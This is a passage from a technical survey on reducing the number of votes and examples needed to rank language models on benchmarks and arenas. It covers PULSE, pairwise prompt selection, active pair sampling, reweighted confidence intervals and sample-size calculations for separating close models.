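On AlpacaEval, most of the saving did not require choosing the examples. UCB-E, which draws them at random, needed 2–3 percentage points less of the table than UCB-E-LRF, which chooses them. But on the two hardest tables, where many instructions performed almost equally well, UCB-E-LRF needed about 10 percentage points less than UCB-E.

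It's unclear how much of those 10 points came from choosing the example. Zhou and colleagues tried a version that kept the predicted scores but drew examples at random, and it did much worse than the full algorithm on the GSM8K instructions. But this version also replaced the uncertainty bonus in step 3 with UCB-E's simpler one. The test therefore shows that the uncertainty estimates matter, but it doesn't separate their effect on the choice of example from their effect on the choice of model.

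### PULSE corrects the predictions

If the factorization predicts scores that are too high on the questions a model hasn't answered, the model's estimated average will also be too high, and the algorithm may pick the wrong winner. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, May 2026) proposes a remedy called PULSE, which uses each newly measured score to correct the predictions for all the questions still unanswered.

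Suppose a test has ten questions. A model has answered four and got three right. It would get three of the other six right, so its true average is 0.6. The factorization predicts 0.9 for each of those three and 0.5 for each of the three it would get wrong. These predictions add up to 4.2, and counting them as real scores gives (3 + 4.2) / 10 = 0.72, which is too high.

PULSE draws one of the six unanswered questions at random and measures it. It takes the difference between the real and predicted scores, multiplies it by six, and adds the result to the total:

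- if the model gets the question right, the difference is 0.1, and the estimate becomes (3 + 4.2 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.78;
- if the model gets it wrong, the difference is −0.5, and the estimate becomes (3 + 4.2 − 3) / 10 = 0.42.

Both outcomes are equally likely, and their average is 0.6, the true value, so the correction has removed the bias. The predictions still narrow the spread, because without them the same procedure would give either 0.9 or 0.3. PULSE averages these estimates over many rounds.

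In general, the estimate for a model after one draw is

(1/n) [ Σ measured scores + λ Σ predicted scores + (S − λŜ) / π ].

The first sum covers the questions measured before the draw, and the second covers those not yet measured. S is the score of the drawn question, Ŝ is its predicted score, and π is the probability of drawing that question, which is 1/6 in the example. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and PULSE lowers it when the predictions seem poor. If the predictions correlate with the true scores at ρ, the best weight reduces the variance to at most 1 − ρ² times the variance from measured scores alone, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it.

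Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on the scores of about 4,400 models across six benchmarks. They used the older half of the models to learn the characteristics of each question, then searched for the best of the newer ones. To control how hard the search was, they built groups of 1,000 strong models in which the top two were about 1, 2 or 3 percentage points apart. They ran each test 500 times.

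PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. A version that treated the predictions as real scores, without correcting them, did worse in every test than UCB-E, which uses no predictions. Tolochinsky and colleagues didn't test UCB-E-LRF, so this doesn't show that it is worse than UCB-E. Their uncorrected version had no uncertainty estimates to guide the choice of model or question.

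PULSE draws its questions at random, so the 46% comes from knowing the list of questions and how older models did on them, rather than from choosing which to ask. Tolochinsky and colleagues suggest choosing the questions as a possible improvement.

### Choosing prompts for pairwise votes

The methods described so far score each model separately. Other researchers have tried choosing examples for evaluations in which a person compares two answers, as in an arena.

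*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to avoid wasting people's time on ties. Its method had both models answer every prompt, then ranked the prompts by how much the models differed in the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers. For two sizes of Flan-T5, the top-ranked fifth of the prompts produced about 54% fewer ties than a random fifth.

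The gains were smaller for other pairs of models. For two sizes of Dolly, the same formula reduced ties by 22%. For Flan-T5 against Dolly, it gave slightly more ties than random order, and an alternative formula reduced them by about 10%. Boubdir and colleagues point out that unrelated models tie less often to begin with. They also warn that favouring prompts on which models differ markedly can under-represent tasks on which they perform alike. They recommend using the method to decide which prompts to judge first, not which to leave out.

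*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method, developed mainly at Google, that goes further by choosing both the pair of models and the prompt, and by deciding when a pair has had enough votes.

#### A running bet on each pair

The stopping rule uses an e-process, which measures evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. Here there are two gamblers, who each start with 1 unit. One bets that users prefer Model A, the other that they prefer Model B. At a moderate stake, each vote multiplies the winner's money by 1.5 and the loser's by 0.5.

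| Vote | Money bet on A | Money bet on B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| A | 1.69 | 0.19 |

If users have no preference, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1, so neither gambler can expect to profit. A gambler who backs the worse model can expect to lose, and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The evaluator can therefore check after every vote, stop as soon as either total reaches 20, and declare that gambler's model the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly would raise the chance of a false result.

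If users prefer A 75% of the time, the bet on A reaches 20 after about 25 votes, but closely matched pairs take much longer. The method adjusts the stake as votes arrive, raising it when the preference looks strong.

#### How the prompts and pairs are chosen

For each pair, the evaluator needs a pool of prompts and a target share for each prompt. The method then draws some prompts more often than their target share, favouring those on which one model is likely to win clearly. To keep the bet fair, it reweights the results much as Arena does for pairs that appear too often. For example, a prompt drawn twice as often as its target share has its multiplier halved. The 5% limit on errors holds even if the prompts are chosen poorly, but the evaluator then needs more votes.

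A language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, is given ten earlier prompts with their winners and a list of the remaining prompts. It returns the ten remaining prompts that it predicts will best separate the two models. It isn't given the models' answers, so the method can choose a prompt before generating the answers to it.

A standard sorting algorithm chooses which pairs of models to compare. Merge sort, one of the two algorithms tested, needs at most 276 comparisons to rank 46 models, out of 1,035 possible pairs. The method also allows a higher risk of error on pairs that would take more effort to settle, and on near-ties, where a mistake does less harm to the ranking.

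#### Results on stored preferences

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on three existing collections of preferences: votes from LMArena; Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a smaller set from Chatbot Arena; and UltraFeedback, which compares answers from 17 models. In each collection, they ranked only a group of models in which every pair had been compared. The table shows the results with quicksort, the other sorting algorithm.

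| Collection | Preferences | Models ranked | Share of preferences used | Agreement | Agreement of Bradley-Terry using all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 140,000 | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 16,000 | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 63,000 | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Agreement measures how often the ranking matches the preferences in the data. A random order scores about 50%, and on LMArena even the best possible prediction for every pair would score only 63.7%, because users often disagree. The LMArena ranking was slightly worse than Bradley-Terry's but saved a large share of the votes, keeping 87% of Bradley-Terry's advantage over a random order with less than a tenth of the votes.

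Choosing the prompts probably accounts for only a small part of the saving. In separate tests on single pairs, prompts chosen by the language model needed fewer votes to reach a verdict than random prompts in 57% of trials on LMArena, 57% on PPE and 59% on UltraFeedback. If the choice made no difference, the figure would be 50%, and the LMArena result has a margin of 7 points either way. These percentages don't show how many votes each win saved. The ranking tests had no version with random prompts, so they don't show how much the full method gains from choosing them.

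Two other ways of choosing prompts did worse than random choice. Favouring prompts on which the winner was hardest to predict beat random choice in only 12% of trials on LMArena. Favouring prompts on which the two answers shared the fewest words beat it 41–44% of the time. Boubdir and colleagues had already argued against using shared words to choose prompts, because two good answers can be worded quite differently.

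### Which steps survive in an arena?

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) divides adaptive evaluation into three steps: choose a task, choose two competitors, and update the ranking. In an arena, users choose the task and the platform does the other two steps. The table below applies this division to the methods in this section. "Several models" means the step relies on scores from several models for the same example.

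| Step | Needs a known list of examples | Needs several models on one example | Needs the right to pick the example | In an arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-E: pick the next model | No | No | No | Survives as a choice of pair |
| UCB-E: use a random example | No | No | No | Survives, with the next user's prompt |
| UCB-E-LRF: predict empty cells | Yes | Yes | No | Lost |
| UCB-E-LRF: measure the most uncertain cell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lost |
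| PULSE: predict and correct | Yes | Yes | No | Lost |
| Prompt prioritisation: judge the most different answers first | Yes | No | Yes | Lost |
| Google method: pick a revealing prompt | Yes | No | Yes | Lost |
| Google method: pick pairs by sorting | No | No | No | Survives |
| Google method: stop when the bet pays off | No | No | No | Survives |

#### The right to pick the example

UCB-E needs the least control over the examples. The published version draws from a fixed list and never gives a model the same example twice, but the approach works with any supply of typical examples, including the prompts that users submit. The platform can still assign more battles to the models whose positions are uncertain, using relative strengths instead of average scores.

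Losing control of the examples matters less for methods that would have drawn them at random anyway. Of the 17 algorithms that Lanctot and colleagues compared, 14 chose tasks at random. The researchers tested the algorithms on simulated scores for eight competitors on 50 tasks, and on the records of eight players of 57 Atari games. Elo ratings with random tasks and random pairs of competitors worked reliably on both datasets.

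Choosing the tasks reduced error in some cases and increased it in others. When the best competitor varied greatly between simulated tasks, an algorithm that picked a representative subset had the lowest average error in identifying and ordering the top three, at 0.037 against 0.050 for Elo. On the Atari records, its error was 0.045, against 0.033 for Elo. Nash averaging, which favours the tasks on which the competitors score worst, had an error of 0.285 in the same simulation and 0.241 in the Atari version. It concentrated on unusual tasks, and its ranking fitted those tasks.

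In the test on LMArena votes, the Google method selected from prompts that users had already sent, for a pair of models they had already judged. A live arena can't select prompts this way, because the votes for a pair don't exist until the platform has drawn the pair and users have written their prompts. A platform could save old prompts and show them to new visitors, but it would then be running a curated human study in which the judge would no longer be the person who wanted the answer.

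#### The known list

In an arena, UCB-E-LRF and PULSE would lose more than the choice of examples, because both depend on a list in which the same example is given to many models. PULSE can predict how a new model will do on a question because thousands of older models have answered it, and its correction needs the exact probability of drawing each question. An arena's evaluator has no list of next week's prompts and doesn't know how likely each one is.

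In the study by Lanctot and colleagues, even the random tasks came from a list. Each Atari game came up repeatedly, so several of their algorithms could build a separate ranking for each game. In an arena, a prompt usually appears only once.

#### Several models on one example

With 100 models, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs for each prompt. A fixed benchmark can compare every pair by scoring each model once on the same example, although the comparisons aren't independent because they all come from the same 100 scores. An arena usually compares only one pair per prompt.

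Low-rank factorization also fails for this reason when each prompt is treated as a separate example. The simplest version has to learn one number for each example, but a new prompt in an arena comes with only one vote. That isn't enough evidence to learn both the prompt's number and how the models differ. The platform would need some other way to connect the prompt with earlier ones, such as its wording or topic.

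Having several answers to one prompt can also save judging. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring What Matters* that when two versions of a model give identical answers, the score for that answer cancels out of the difference between the versions' scores, so nobody needs to judge it to compare them.

#### Sorting and stopping

The sorting algorithm selects two models at a time to compare. An arena platform can supply any pair, although Arena itself selects pairs differently. The running bet requires only a sequence of votes on that pair. If the evaluator accepts the users' mix of prompts as the target, the correction factor for oversampled prompts becomes 1.

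The error limit then depends on the users, because it assumes that the chance of preferring one model to the other, averaged over the prompts they send, stays the same while the test runs. With a fixed pool, the evaluator can keep the prompts the same. In an arena, users may give a pair of models coding questions at the start of the week and requests for poems at the end, and the test would then combine votes from two different mixes of prompts.

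## What can be gained by choosing only the pair of models?

An arena platform can't choose the next prompt, but it can use earlier votes to choose which two models answer it, a method called active sampling. In the simulations described below, active sampling reduced the number of votes needed by between 5% and about 37%, depending on the quantity being estimated and how much the models differed in strength.

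### The sampling rule in the Chatbot Arena paper

The more votes a pair of models already has, the less one more vote adds. Chiang and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing pairs. The confidence interval for a pair's win rate has a width proportional to √(v/n), where n is the number of votes on the pair and v is their variance. The platform draws pair a with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that interval:

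P(a) ∝ √(v_a / n_a) − √(v_a / (n_a + 1)).

Suppose users have voted 100 times on A against B and 400 times on C against D, and both pairs have a variance of 1.

- A and B: 1/√100 − 1/√101 = 0.100000 − 0.099504 = 0.000496
- C and D: 1/√400 − 1/√401 = 0.050000 − 0.049938 = 0.000062

For large n, the difference is close to 1/(2n^1.5), so a pair with four times as many votes is drawn about one-eighth as often. The platform therefore draws A and B about eight times as often as C and D.

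The variance has less influence. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule with v set to p(1 − p), where p is the pair's win rate. This makes v 0.25 for two evenly matched models and 0.09 for a pair that splits 90 to 10. When both pairs have the same number of votes, the platform draws the even pair 1.7 times as often. But the even pair then gains votes, which lowers its chance of being drawn again. In the long run, the number of votes on each pair becomes proportional to the fifth root of v, and the even pair ends up with only about 23% more votes. In practice, the rule mostly evens out the number of votes per pair.

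Chiang and colleagues tested the rule by simulation. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 213,576 historical votes, treated the fitted strengths as true, and generated new votes from them.

| What the platform estimates | Votes needed, random pairs | Votes needed, active sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of every pair, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 35% |
| Score of every model, to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

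The leaderboard publishes scores, so the second row is the relevant one for its readers.

### Why the scores gain so little

Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, each with its own win rate. If each win rate is estimated separately, a vote on A against B adds nothing to the estimate of how often A beats C, so the votes have to be spread carefully across pairs. Bradley-Terry uses only 49 independent strengths, and the same vote helps to estimate A's strength and therefore A's chances against every opponent. Votes on random pairs already provide this shared information.

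In a small example, models A, B and C are equally strong. Users have voted 100 times on A against B and 100 times on B against C, but never on A against C. The platform can still estimate the gap between A and C by adding the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C. The table gives the typical error in each estimated gap, in Arena points.

| | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
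| After the first 200 votes | 35 | 35 | 49 |
| 100 more votes on A against C | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 100 more votes on A against B | 25 | 35 | 43 |

The missing pair is the best choice for the next 100 votes. But even if the platform uses them for A against B, the error for A and C falls from 49 points to 43.

The gain is also small because Chiang and colleagues designed the rule to narrow the intervals on win rates. A rule designed for scores might do better.

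The simulated votes also followed a Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a gap inferred through other opponents was always right on average. With real votes, the inferred gap may be wrong even on average, as Bakshi and colleagues found for related models. Choosing the pair therefore matters far more than the 5% suggests for a developer comparing two versions of one model.

### Choosing pairs by information

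*Fewer Battles, More Gain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses pairs to make the scores more precise. It uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data lets us estimate an unknown quantity. Under Bradley-Terry, one battle gives p(1 − p) units of information about the gap between two models' strengths, where p is the probability that the first model wins.

| Gap in Arena score | Favourite's chance of winning | Information | Share of the maximum |
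|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.230 | 92% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 0.182 | 73% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.083 | 33% |

A result that everyone expected adds little information. But the opponents don't have to be very close, since a battle between models 100 rating points apart gives almost as much information as an even one.

Another battle between two models adds little if earlier battles have already measured the gap between them well. Liu and colleagues therefore combine the information from all the battles in a matrix and choose the next pair using one of two standard criteria from experimental design. A-optimality minimises the average variance of the estimated scores. D-optimality maximises the determinant of the matrix, which shrinks the joint confidence region for the models' true strengths.

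To choose a single extra battle by D-optimality, the platform multiplies p(1 − p) by the current variance of the estimated gap for each pair and picks the pair with the largest product. In the three-model example, the variance after 200 votes is 0.08 for A and C and 0.04 for each of the other pairs, on the log-odds scale. All three pairs are evenly matched, so p(1 − p) is 0.25 for each. The product is therefore 0.02 for A and C and 0.01 for each of the other pairs, and the platform picks A and C.

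Liu and colleagues report that their method used votes more efficiently and gave more reliable results than existing methods on both simulated and real data. At least one small arena uses the same approach. In the game described in Pax Historia's *Pax Arena Methodology*, players choose between two AI models' outputs without knowing which model wrote each, and the site picks the pairs by A-optimality, which mainly favours new models and close matches.

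### Inclusion Arena's search for similar opponents

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that inserts battles into conversations in two apps, one for chatting with fictional characters and one for everyday tasks. By July 2025, the platform had 501,003 usable comparisons of 49 models. It handles new models and established ones differently.

A new model first goes through placement matches, which work like looking up a word in a dictionary:

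1. The new model plays a fixed number of battles against the model in the middle of the ranking.
2. If it wins more than it loses, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half.
3. The search stops when the results are close to even or fewer than three models remain.

A binary search on a board of 49 models takes at most five or six rounds. Wang and colleagues used ten battles per round in one of their tests, which would place a model after about 50 or 60 battles. But a model 100 points stronger than its opponent still has an 11% chance of losing most of the ten battles in a round, which would send the search to the wrong half. The resulting score is only a starting point for later battles to correct.

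After placement, the platform uses proximity sampling, which pairs models whose scores differ by less than a threshold and favours pairs that have met least often. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models spread over 1,000 points. At the best threshold, the total variance of the scores was 37% lower than with random pairs after 10,000 battles, and 32% lower after a million. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes, so a platform could reach the same precision with about a third fewer votes.

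This gain is much larger than the one Chiang and colleagues found for scores, partly because the simulated models varied so widely. Two random models were 333 points apart on average, a gap at which the stronger model wins 87% of the time. Random pairing therefore wasted many battles on pairs whose winner was easy to predict.

A threshold can also be too narrow. If models are compared only with their immediate neighbours in the ranking, the platform has to estimate the gap between the first and last models through a long chain of others, and the errors add up. In another simulation by Wang and colleagues, the best threshold was about 150 points.

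The gain was smaller with real votes. Wang and colleagues replayed 1,093,875 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, using the first 20% to set initial scores. They then added the rest either by proximity or in the original order, which reproduced Arena's own sampling. Proximity did worse until the threshold reached about 250 points. With wider thresholds, it came within 3.07 points of the final scores after using 66% of the votes, while Arena's sampling needed 75% to come within 3.00. Proximity therefore used about 12% fewer votes, with a slightly larger error. The final scores came from the same votes, so the test measures how quickly each method approached Arena's published scores, not whether those scores were right.

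Proximity sampling also makes the ranking depend more on the Bradley-Terry model. If the strongest and weakest chatbots never meet, there are no votes to check the model's prediction for that pair against. Wang and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem on their platform. When they fitted a more flexible model with two numbers per chatbot, the second number varied less in their data than in Chatbot Arena's, so a single strength per chatbot described their users' votes better.

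### What the theory of active ranking allows

Researchers were studying how to choose pairs for comparison long before chatbot arenas existed. According to Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) reduced the number of comparisons by assuming that the items lie in a low-dimensional space. For example, suppose a user has an ideal answer length and prefers whichever model comes closest to it. If one model writes short answers, one medium and one long, the medium one can't come last. This rules out two of the six possible rankings, so the user may not need to make every comparison. But this line of work assumes that the same comparison always has the same outcome, whereas arena users often disagree.

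Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, studied comparisons with random outcomes. They rank each item by its average chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, which is the Borda score mentioned earlier. Their algorithm can sort items into any groups, such as the top ten and the rest:

1. Each undecided item plays one opponent, drawn at random from all the others.
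2. The algorithm updates each item's win rate and the margin of error around it.
3. Once an item's win rate is clearly on one side of the boundary between two groups, the algorithm assigns it to a group. The item then plays only when another item draws it as an opponent.
4. The process repeats until every item has a group.

The algorithm adapts by choosing which items to keep comparing, and it never seeks out closely matched pairs. It doesn't assume that win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model or any other pattern. Heckel and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons it needs is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible.

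They then showed that an algorithm can gain at most a logarithmic factor by assuming such a pattern, as long as no outcome is close to certain. Bradley-Terry lets a platform learn about a pair from other battles, but each battle gives only limited information, and telling two close models apart takes a lot of it.

The Bradley-Terry assumption helps much more when outcomes are nearly certain. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, and both almost always beat the other 98 models. Their average win rates then differ by less than one percentage point, so it would take thousands of battles against random opponents to tell them apart. A dozen or so direct battles would usually show that A is better. Under Bradley-Terry, A must then also have the higher average win rate, because each model has a single strength that applies against every opponent. Without the assumption, B could still have the better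 record against the other 98 models.

These results give little indication of how many fewer battles an arena would need, since a logarithmic factor could hide a difference of 5% or 50%. The guarantees are also very conservative. On a board of 427 models, with a 5% risk of error, the algorithm would need about 105,000 battles for a model whose win rate is five percentage points above that of the nearest model across the boundary. Text Arena's total is about 43,000 votes per model.

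*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) extends adaptive pair choice to arenas with several objectives. Its method looks for every model that no rival can beat on one objective without doing worse on another. The method's guarantees apply whenever a bigger gap in strength means a higher chance of winning, but they don't yet cover ties.

### Looking only for the best model

Choosing pairs helps more when the question is narrower, such as which model is best. Zhou and colleagues left open how to find the best model efficiently when users supply the examples. Sargent and colleagues tested a version of this problem using ten language models' answers to real prompts, with votes simulated by another AI model that scores answers.

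In each trial, the platform had 10,000 battles to identify the best of ten models. With random pairs, it correctly separated the best model from the other nine in 38% of trials. A targeted policy raised this to 52% by using 90% of the battles on pairs that included at least one model that might still be the best, and choosing the remaining pairs at random.

A third version added an AI judge's predictions of users' preferences on 30,000 prompts without votes, and used the real votes to correct the judge's errors. It used the same targeted pairs and succeeded in 74% of trials. The judge's predictions therefore helped more than the choice of pairs.

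### Choosing pairs for speed, cost and user experience

A platform may also choose pairs for reasons other than precision. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena inside a code editor, where programmers see two suggested continuations of their code and accept one with a keystroke. The editor waits for both suggestions before showing either, so the slower model determines the delay. Programmers voted less often when the delay was longer.

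Chi and colleagues therefore favoured fast pairs. They drew models i and j with probability

p(i, j) ∝ exp(θ_ij / τ),

where they adjusted the values of θ to minimise the expected delay, based on past response times. The temperature τ controls the trade-off. At a low temperature, nearly all battles go to the fastest pairs, while at a high one, every pair has about the same chance. They used temperatures between 5 and 10 to keep a variety of pairs. The median delay fell from 1.61 seconds to 1.07, and each of the ten models still received at least 2,000 votes.

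In this arena, a method that counts only the information in each vote would ignore how likely a pair is to get one. Over three months, the system made more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions. A slow pair might be more informative if someone votes on it, but a fast pair is more likely to get a vote.

Choosing the pair could also save money. Sargent and colleagues simulated four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). If an AI judge predicted people's preferences perfectly, the platform could draw the expensive models less often and cut costs by 53% with about the same precision. With a moderately good judge the saving was 14%, and with a useless one it was close to zero.

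Arena samples pairs roughly uniformly, with extra battles for new and leading models, which is simpler than any of these methods. In its April 2026 policy, Arena justified the exceptions by "leaderboard integrity and user experience". *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, is probably later because it also covers agent mode. It gives the same reasons but doesn't mention new or leading models. Neither version gives the size of the adjustments, so outsiders can't tell whether the practice has changed.

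Giving new models extra battles makes sense under almost any of the methods above, because new models have the fewest votes. Suppose 100 models are in rotation and the site collects 12,500 votes a day. With uniform sampling, a new model would get 250 votes a day and take four days to reach Arena's minimum of 1,000. If it were five times as likely as each other model to be picked on each draw, it would reach the minimum within a day.

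For leading models, the benefit comes mainly from having more battles, and it hardly matters which of them face each other. The ten leading models in the July 2025 votes lay within 63 points of one another, so any battle between two of them carries at least 97% of the maximum information. In some categories, the top models need more votes. Sargent and colleagues note that the first-placed model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. Other researchers have objected to unequal sampling as unfair, a dispute discussed later.

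### Confidence intervals when past votes steer the pairs

Votes determine which models lead, so giving leading models extra battles makes sampling depend on past votes. This can bias the results. Suppose many models each have a true win rate of exactly 50%. Each plays two battles, the platform drops those that lose both, and the rest play eight more. The dropped models end with an observed win rate of 0%, while the rest average about 53%.

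| Result of the first two battles | Share of models | Expected final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lost both | 25% | 0% |
| Won one | 50% | 50% |
| Won both | 25% | 60% |

The average recorded win rate is 40%, though every model's true rate is 50%. Models with unlucky early results play no more games, so their recorded rates stay low, while models with lucky early results keep playing and their rates move back towards 50%.

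Inverse-probability weighting prevents this bias if the platform keeps some chance of drawing every pair and records that chance before each battle. At each step, Chiang and colleagues give a pair the value H/P if the platform draws it and 0 otherwise, where H is the vote and P is the probability of drawing the pair then. If the pair's true win rate is θ, the expected value is P × θ/P = θ. Because P cancels out, the average over all the steps is unbiased even if past votes changed P.

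An unbiased estimate doesn't guarantee a valid confidence interval. Sargent and colleagues proved that reweighted intervals for Bradley-Terry scores are valid in large samples under these conditions:

- Every pair's probability stays above some fixed minimum.
- The probabilities settle down over time.
- The platform picks the pair before it knows how the user will vote.
- No model beats another every time.
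- Prompts and preferences come from a population that doesn't change.

Chiang and colleagues had already named the first two conditions in 2024, and Sargent and colleagues showed why the first one matters. If the probability of choosing a pair falls towards zero, a platform can't reliably estimate that pair's win rate at the usual speed, where four times as many battles halve the error. Even an AI judge doesn't solve this when people's preferences vary.

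They then tested four policies for choosing pairs on the ten models described above. The simulated votes didn't follow Bradley-Terry, so the aim was to recover the Bradley-Terry scores that fit best when every pair is weighted equally. Each policy drew 10% of its pairs at random. The table shows the share of 90% intervals that contained the true difference between two models' scores, for the pair with the lowest share out of all 45.

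| How the platform chose pairs | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the current top five | 40% | 88% |
| Mostly models with similar scores | 50% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| Extra battles for the top 30% of models, modelled on Arena's 2025 practice | 72% | 88% |

Reweighting brought the intervals' coverage close to the intended 90% under every policy. The 2024 rule did equally well without reweighting because it spreads votes almost evenly. The fourth policy tripled the weight of each leading model, so apart from the random draws, two leaders were nine times as likely to be paired as two lower-ranked models. Without reweighting, this policy's intervals failed to contain the target value much too often.

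A live arena can't fully meet the conditions. Arena requires a public model in every battle, so it never compares two unreleased models, and it stops sampling retired models altogether. New models keep being added, so the sampling probabilities never settle permanently. Inclusion Arena departs further from the conditions, because its threshold excludes most battles between models with very different ratings.

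Sargent and colleagues' intervals also assume that the time of analysis was chosen in advance, but people check a leaderboard every day. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) points out that most methods for ranking models don't allow for such repeated checks, which make it more likely that one model will wrongly appear to be ahead of another. Arena also waits for a model's rating to stabilise before listing it, so the votes partly determine when Arena first publishes the model's score.

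The running bet described earlier does allow repeated checks. According to Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of bet to rank language models as votes arrive. Their method produces a partial ordering, which leaves two models unranked relative to each other until the votes can separate them.

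## How many votes separate two close models, and would choosing prompts reduce the number?

An arena needs roughly 300,000 direct votes to separate two models whose scores differ by two points, but only about 130 if they differ by 100. Choosing the prompts would save few of those votes when the models are close. When the type of prompt affects which model wins, the platform can usually get most of the saving by sorting the votes by prompt type after users cast them.

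### Why halving the margin takes four times the votes

Suppose users prefer Model B to Model A with probability p. The preference margin, δ, is the distance of p from one half, so a model that wins 53% of its battles has a margin of 0.03. The platform has to estimate p from n votes. For closely matched models, a single vote has a variance of about 1/4, so the observed win rate has a standard error (its typical random error) of about

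√(1/(4n)) = 1/(2√n).

For two closely matched models, the standard error of the observed win rate is about 5 percentage points after 100 votes and 2.5 points after 400. Halving the error takes four times as many votes, and so does detecting a margin half as large.

The exact number depends on how much risk the evaluator accepts. At 5% significance, the evaluator declares a winner only if the observed win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To pass that threshold 90% of the time (90% power), the true win rate has to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it. The margin must therefore equal 3.24 standard errors:

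δ = 3.24 / (2√n), which gives n ≈ 2.63/δ².

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends this formula for planning preference studies. Applied to Arena's scale, it gives these numbers:

| Gap in Arena score | Margin δ | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.140 | 134 |
| 50 points | 0.071 | 510 |
| 20 points | 0.029 | 3,200 |
| 7 points | 0.010 | 26,000 |
| 2 points | 0.0029 | 317,000 |

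A study that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that two models are equal. A study with 500 votes would miss a 20-point gap about three times in four. Lee therefore suggests publishing the win rate together with the smallest margin the study could detect. For 500 votes, that margin is 0.073, or about 51 points.

Lee also suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and putting it into the formula. A model that wins 28 of 50 pilot votes has an estimated margin of 0.06, which means collecting 731 votes. But the standard error after 50 votes is 0.07, so the true margin could easily be zero or 0.15. It is safer to decide in advance what margin would matter and plan to collect enough votes to detect it.

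### A two-point gap on the November 2026 leaderboard

On 30 November 2026, the top ten models on Text Arena lay within 26 points of one another, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Claude Opus 4.6 was seventh with 1,503 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501. With a two-point lead, the higher model is expected to be preferred 50.3% of the time. Text Arena collects 12,500 votes a day, so confirming that lead would take about 25 days even if every vote went to this pair.

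Votes from each model's battles with other opponents also help, but less than votes between the two models themselves. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) bounds the error in an estimated gap using effective resistance, a quantity from electrical circuits. Each pair of models that users have compared acts like a wire, and more votes lower its resistance. The lower the effective resistance between two models, the smaller the bound on the error.

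In the earlier example of three equally strong models, with 100 votes on A against B and 100 on B against C, the resistance from A to C is 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50. Those 200 votes are therefore as informative about A and C as 50 direct votes. With ten shared opponents instead of one, the ten parallel routes reduce the resistance to 1/500, so 2,000 indirect votes are equivalent to 500 direct ones. In both cases, it takes four indirect votes to match one direct vote. Separating two models with a two-point gap would therefore take about 1.3 million indirect votes, even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right.

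The published intervals suggest a number higher than 1.3 million votes. Opus 4.6 had 84,109 votes and an interval of ±3 points, and Opus 4.7 had 64,030 votes and an interval of ±4. If the errors are independent, the gap between the models is 2 ± 5 points, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. For 90% power, the gap's interval would have to shrink to about ±1.2, which takes 17 times as many votes, or around 2.5 million for the two models together. This estimate is rough because Arena rounds its intervals. It exceeds 1.3 million partly because battles against much stronger or weaker opponents carry less information.

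Combining the existing votes with new direct votes would reduce the 317,000 needed by only about 6%. Arena also seemed to have nearly stopped collecting votes on these models. A week earlier, IT之家 had listed slightly higher totals for both, at 84,188 and 64,074.

The two models are also versions of the same product, and Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between such versions are more lopsided than the scores imply. If their multiplier of 1.19 applied here, about 224,000 direct votes would be enough.

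#### When more votes don't help

All these numbers assume that votes are independent. If something shifts many votes together, such as a week of unusual traffic, the resulting error doesn't average out. Lee calculated the effect for a margin of 0.05, which requires 1,051 votes if they are independent. A correlation of 0.0001 between all the votes raises this to 1,174, and with a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes gives 90% power.

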